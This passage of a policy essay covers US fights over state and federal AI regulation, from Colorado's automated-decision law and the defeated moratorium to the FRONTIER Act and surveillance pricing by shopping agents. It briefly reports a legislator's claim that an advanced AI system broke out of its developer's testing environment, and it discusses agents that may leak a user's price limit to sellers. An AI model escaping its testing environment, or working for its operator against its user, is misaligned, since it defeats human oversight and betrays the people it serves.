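| Explanation of a refusal | Main reasons and the score's role | The decision and the score's role, within 30 days |
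| Correction of false data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

She can still find and correct the false eviction, but the landlord no longer has to look for patterns across all its applicants. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is stronger in some respects. It requires a human reviewer to be trained, to consider the underlying evidence and not to default to the software's answer, whereas the 2024 law left "human review" undefined. It also voids contract clauses that make one company cover liability for another's discriminatory use of these systems. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to check their contracts for such clauses immediately.

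Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules and consumer rights, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues.

Much now depends on his rules. The October draft presumes that software influenced a decision if its output was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful letting agent may reach the same answer independently. That is true, but companies can rebut the presumption, and without it a landlord could answer every complaint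 by saying that the agent decided. Crenshaw also wanted at least twelve months to comply and an estimate of the costs, which the department had not provided. The cost of complying with even the slimmer law is therefore still unknown.

CFA, EPIC and Fairplay welcomed the draft as a positive step, according to EPIC, but warned that some provisions would let deployers evade responsibility.

### The moratorium in Congress

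In May 2025, before Colorado's first law took effect, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. States could still have passed such laws, but the moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

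The words "automated decision systems" would have extended the ban well beyond chatbots, to tenant screening and probably to the fraud scores that Winters investigated in Washington.

The House passed the bill on 22 May. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, as long as each provision really concerns the budget. Senate Republicans therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Public Citizen called this "backdoor preemption" in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

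The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed the provision to go ahead. Winters responded that the provision "should have been stopped procedurally" in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Dangerous Decision by Senate Parliamentarian to Allow Moratorium* (2025).

On 29 June Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, agreed to shorten the ban from ten years to five and to exempt some general laws, including those on children's safety and deceptive practices. A law that "disproportionately burdens" AI would lose that exemption. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) argued that the compromise was worse than the original. That is debatable because the ban would have been shorter, but the new phrase would have given companies an argument against almost any law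 that cost them money.

Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear the moratorium would fail. Still, the opposition was unusually broad, including 40 attorneys general, 260 state legislators from both parties and the conservative House Freedom Caucus. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

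### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium mainly feared having fifty different sets of rules. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* argued that companies that sell nationwide tend to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so California's legislature in effect writes rules for Nebraskans, who cannot vote it out. It also argued that companies that refuse to do this may withhold products from some states. The group wanted a national framework eventually, but only once lawmakers knew how to write one.

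In *Senators, Vote to Remove this Dangerous AI Moratorium*, Winters (2025) called the patchwork a "speculative fear" because states had introduced many bills but passed very few, and many of those were procedural or even helped AI companies. He argued that even if fifty comprehensive laws did pass, Congress could settle any conflicts then with a national standard, instead of stopping the states first. He and Williams had already argued that a thousand state bills were a sign of healthy government, since Congress could learn from what worked.

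The first answer was fair in June 2025 but is getting weaker as states pass more laws. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they differ from Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explained in *A view from DC* that California covers only systems that substantially replace human judgment, while Colorado covers those that materially influence a decision. The Denver landlord's software, with an agent who really reviews each file, could fall under Colorado's law but outside California's. California also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado's new law has no size exemption. So a single compliance system is less likely to be enough than Williams and Winters expected.

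A company can handle these differences by following the stricter rule, as with the chatbot bills, so they are not conflicts. But it has to pay lawyers to find out which rule is stricter, and Winters's second answer, which is about conflicts, does little to reduce that cost.

The second answer also relies on Congress, in which Winters has little faith. He and Williams wrote that EPIC and CFA had asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law for over 25 years without success, and saw no reason to expect better on AI. If they are right, companies may wait a long time for a national standard. But the same history is an even stronger argument against the moratorium, which would have removed the state laws immediately and put nothing in their place. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, agreed at the House hearing that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but thought a moratorium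 would give Congress less reason to act.

At the same hearing, a Chamber of Commerce executive said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI individually. That comparison supports Winters more than the moratorium, because the European Union passed an AI law covering all its member states.

Many representatives also worried about losing an AI race with China. Williams and Winters replied that the country should aim for "safe and responsible innovation", but they didn't show that state laws don't slow companies down. They could have pointed out that sending a letter to a rejected tenant in Denver has no obvious effect on the race. The China argument is stronger against laws for developers of the most advanced models, such as the one California passed later in 2025.

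### Would consumer protection law have survived?

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft the moratorium, said critics had misread it. He told Privacy Daily that states could still enforce laws on deceptive business practices "as long as they don't specifically target artificial intelligence".

The House text largely supports him. It exempted requirements under generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. Pennsylvania's later suit against Character.AI and Winters's complaint against therapist chatbots could probably have gone ahead because both relied mainly on such laws.

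But a defendant could have argued for months about which ordinary product is "comparable" to a companion chatbot. The condition in Obernolte's statement also excluded the laws in dispute. Colorado's law targeted AI by design, as does the model chatbot bill that Winters later helped write. A general deception law can punish a landlord who lies about screening software, but not one who says nothing. It also would not have required the landlord to reveal the false eviction or hear an appeal. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the House hearing that traditional consumer law could not deal with every harm specific to AI.

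Winters also overstated the moratorium's reach in places. His June post described it as an outright ban, although the Senate version made it a condition of funding. He listed controls on building data centres among the laws it would prohibit, but the text covered models and systems, not buildings.

### The executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to get much the same result without Congress. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, went through the order section by section:

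- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The secretary of commerce was to review existing state laws, identify those that burden innovation, and make states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- The chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.
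- The chair of the FTC was to use the federal ban on deception against state laws that require AI to alter "truthful outputs".

The order also asked two presidential advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would override state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state procurement.

An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, but a president's instructions to his own officials are not statutes. An agency can override a state by regulation only if Congress has given it that power. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Conditions on grants have to fit the laws that created the grants. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws* added that the threat of a lawsuit or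 lost money might discourage states anyway.

In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025), Winters called the order "unworkable" and a "last-ditch effort to prop up Big Tech". He also said it was meant to "punish and intimidate" state lawmakers. Later events support the charge of intimidation better than they support "unworkable". The order singled out Colorado's law, and five months later the Justice Department had gone to court and Colorado had replaced the law. The order was not the only cause, since Polis had wanted changes from the start and xAI had also sued, but it probably hurt the law's defenders.

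The FTC followed in July 2026, voting 2–0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. According to the draft, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The theory seems to be that if a state makes a developer change an accurate score because it disadvantages one group, the changed score deceives people. The FTC would then be using Section 5, the statute behind Winters's complaints to the agency, against the kind of state law he defends.

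EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory also fits the Denver case poorly, because removing someone else's eviction from an applicant's file makes her score more accurate. Colorado's replacement also drops the duty of care against discrimination that the theory addressed.

The federal government has also supported a challenge to a new Minnesota law that bans AI tools that "nudify" photographs of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds in July 2026, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*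 reported that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI appealed. Because the case is about free speech, even a win for xAI would not establish that a federal agency can override state AI laws.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", which came close to admitting that the executive order could not create one.

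## The 2026 federal AI bill and the choice between present harms and catastrophic risks

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had been on opposite sides over the moratorium, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which proposed a national standard. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it. According to Charlie Bullock, who studies catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, motivated her to support the draft (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

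Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm, for example through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The draft set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers that build the most advanced models and have revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework would have explained how they judge whether a model could do such harm, protect it from theft and respond to incidents. A licensed outside auditor would have checked their compliance and assessed their precautions every six months. Developers would have had to report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

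The government could fine a company for failing to hire an auditor, but Bullock found it unclear whether a company had to act on an auditor's criticisms.

In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* also reported the three-year bar. The bar would have displaced the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for the most advanced models, and a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. It would have spared generally applicable laws, as well as rules on how companies offer or use AI after release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* called the clause far narrower than the moratorium but warned that many state laws do not separate development from use.

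The model chatbot bill that Winters co-wrote shows the difficulty. It bars chatbots from implying that they are licensed therapists. A company could comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, which happens after release, or by retraining the model, which counts as development. Bullock expected judges to consider what a law does in practice, whatever its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses that federal law barred the state from giving. By that reasoning, a chatbot rule would probably be struck down if companies could obey it only by retraining the model, but it might survive if a filter were enough.

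Bullock also thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement AI law. That seems too strong for the law's duties on landlords, because a letter explaining a refusal has little to do with developing the software.

### Why Winters would not amend it

Winters rejected the draft the next day. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), he said it would let AI companies "do whatever they want with impunity" while often preventing states from protecting their residents. He urged Congress to advance bills on privacy, AI-generated scams, liability for dangerous chatbots, surveillance pricing and data centres instead of supporting or amending the draft.

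Winters refused to try to amend the draft, even though it was explicitly open to suggested changes. Amendments could have narrowed the preemption clause, but he also objected that the bill dealt with the wrong problems, and no plausible amendment would have turned a bill about catastrophic risk into the five bills he wanted.

He overstated the case. Fines of $1 million a day are not impunity, even if the duties they enforced were weak. He also said the draft did nothing for Americans' pocketbooks or livelihoods, although it set penalties for some financial crimes committed with AI and required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. His criticism of the bargain as a whole was better supported. Bullock, who considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, still judged it "net-negative" because it would have overridden state laws on subjects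 such as child safety without replacing them.

### A federal floor or one rulebook

Two weeks later CFA joined more than 130 organisations in a letter to congressional leaders, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The coalition asked for "a strong federal floor" on which states could build, and said Congress should leave state laws alone until it could offer far stronger protections on each subject.

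The coalition argued that development and deployment can't be separated in practice, because developers can prevent dangerous behaviour only through training. This is too absolute, since companies also filter their models' outputs. But the signatories could point out that the leading developers treat filters as a last line of defence in their own safety documents. Their argument about cost was better. A state attorney general with a small budget might never sue if a rich company could spend years disputing whether the state's law regulated "development". Preemption could then protect companies even from laws that a court would have upheld. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the clause, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

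Industry groups wanted a single rulebook. In January, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argued for preempting some state laws temporarily while Congress developed a lasting framework. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue, because CCIA assumed that preemption would speed up the adoption of AI. The estimate also predates the June draft and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence for the effect of a clause limited to development.

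Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a more persuasive example at a December panel, which Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. A company cannot resolve this conflict by following the stricter law, because each is strict about something different. But these laws concern how online services operate, so the June draft would probably have left the conflict in place.

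### The bill in December 2026

On 23 July the same six representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a reworked version of the draft's main safety provisions. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with at least $10 billion in recent AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the June draft lacked. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings.

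The sponsors narrowed preemption too. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still regulate the use of AI and protect minors. On 19 November Trahan went further and released a summary of a proposal that would let more protective state laws stand even on those three subjects. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. The House referred the July bill to committee the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

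Trahan's change would give the coalition much of the floor it asked for, but it would not address Winters's complaint that Congress was working on the wrong problems.

### Kitchen tables and shopping agents

In September, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) set out its own priorities in *Kitchen Table AI Policy*, which proposed building AI policy around privacy, personal autonomy, fairness, safety, affordability and "sanity", and concentrating on the damage AI companies are doing today. On 10 November, a week after the midterm elections, CFA promoted a "Blueprint for a Consumer-First Congress", and on 18 November it released an AI policy toolkit for local governments.

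Winters himself wrote the Consumer Federation of America's October post, *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. He called them "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because they get more data, trust and access, with less responsibility.

Surveillance pricing means using personal data to decide what to charge a particular customer. Suppose three people want a hotel room on the same night, and each room costs the hotel $40 to provide. Ana is going to her sister's wedding and would pay up to $300, Tom would pay $180 and a student would pay $100. If the hotel has to charge everyone the same, it does best at $180, which brings in two guests and a profit of $280. If it knows each guest's limit, it can charge everyone $5 less than that limit. (The figures are invented.)

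| Guest | Most they would pay | Single price | Price based on personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $300 | $180 | $295 |
| Tom | $180 | $180 | $175 |
| Student | $100 | No room | $95 |

The student now gets a room, which is the usual economic argument for personalised prices. But the hotel's profit rises by $165 and Ana pays $115 more, while Tom and the student are each only $5 better off.

An ordinary website has to guess Ana's limit from clues such as her address and browsing history, but she told her agent to spend no more than $300, and it has read the wedding invitation. If the company behind the agent shares this with the hotel, the hotel can charge her $295, and she may never learn what Tom paid. An agent that worked only for Ana would keep her limit secret and look for a cheaper hotel, so the danger depends on who pays the agent's operator. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT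 Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raised the same doubt about whom an agent serves when it recommends an airline or hotel and may be earning a commission. There is less doubt about whom a retailer's own agent serves. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argued that Walmart's agent, Sparky, works for Walmart and collects data that could entrench surveillance pricing.

The New Republic's *AI Isn't Just Spying on You. It's Tricking You Into Spending More* cited an estimate that price differences on Instacart, a grocery delivery app, could cost some customers up to $1,200 a year. Companies also vary prices at random to test them, so different prices do not prove that a seller used personal data.

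This case also shows the limits of enforcing old laws, the approach Winters prefers. In August 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy about what it calls "personalized pricing". Novak (2026) reports in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'* that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said companies may break the law if they don't tell consumers how their data sets a price, but that the agency cannot ban the practice in all circumstances. A company might therefore satisfy the FTC by giving Ana a notice and still charge her $295. To protect her from the price itself, Congress or her state would probably have to pass a new law.

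### Two ways of deciding what comes first

Winters usually starts from harm that has already happened to someone, such as a chatbot giving a false licence number. People who worry about catastrophes cannot wait for that kind of evidence, so they rely on tests of what models can do and on smaller incidents that suggest worse ones. In *Generating Harms* (2023), Winters called AI's existential dangers speculative, which is a judgement about the evidence and does not deny the risk. The evidence has grown since then. When she introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In the June letter it signed, CFA also warned that AI is improving the tools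 for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

The two approaches also differ in how they count victims. Americans lose an estimated $148 billion a year to online scams, a figure that includes scams that don't use AI, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Sends Letter to Congress to Stop Growing Threat of Tech-Enabled Scams*. If a gang used AI to steal $1,000 from each of a million people, the $1 billion loss would probably not count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, which requires a single incident involving a weapon, a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. Conversely, a consumer agency that ranked problems by number of complaints would put an engineered pandemic last, because no one would complain about one before it began.

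The strongest objection to Winters's approach is that complaints and lawsuits come too late for a disaster. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance, but only up to what the company can pay. A company worth $1 billion would lose no more in court over a $100 billion disaster than over a $1 billion one. Bullock added that governments cannot build technical expertise in days or even months. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock saw this as a preview of how officials will improvise if Congress gives them no proper powers, and he thought people who rejected the draft out of hand had missed the urgency.

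Winters did not address this objection in his June statement. He has defended Colorado's impact assessments, and his model chatbot bill requires monthly checks for risks, both of which apply before anyone is hurt. But checks on a chatbot already in use would not catch a dangerous model that a company was using only internally, a case the FRONTIER Act does cover. The closest thing to a reply is the coalition's complaint that the June draft would not have made any company keep a dangerous product off the market. That was a good answer in June, but it is weaker against the July bill, which would let the government suspend a model.

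Bullock and Winters both want federal action, so they disagree less than it seems about which level of government should act. Bullock wanted federal regulators because states lack the capacity to supervise complex audits. Under the Illinois law, for example, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and he expected the auditors to compete for business by being lenient. All five kinds of bill on Winters's list were for Congress, but unlike industry, he wants states to remain free to go further. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, suggested that states keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

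### Allies against preemption

AI safety groups and consumer groups have repeatedly opposed preemption together. Common Sense Media (2025) announced that it had led 77 organisations against the moratorium alongside Encode, an AI safety group, and Fairplay, the children's group that later helped write the chatbot bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, signed the same June 2026 letter as CFA. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said states had already done far more for child safety and consumers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another safety group, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake".

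Their reasons differed, though, and the July bill made the difference clear. Bullock had said that most safety advocates would drop their opposition if Congress preempted only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with equivalent federal ones. When the sponsors moved towards that bargain, he called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Encode said it was "meaningfully better" than the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Under the bargain, consumer groups would lose few of the state laws they care about most, but they would not gain a privacy law or a ban on surveillance pricing. Some safety groups still had reservations about preemption. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.
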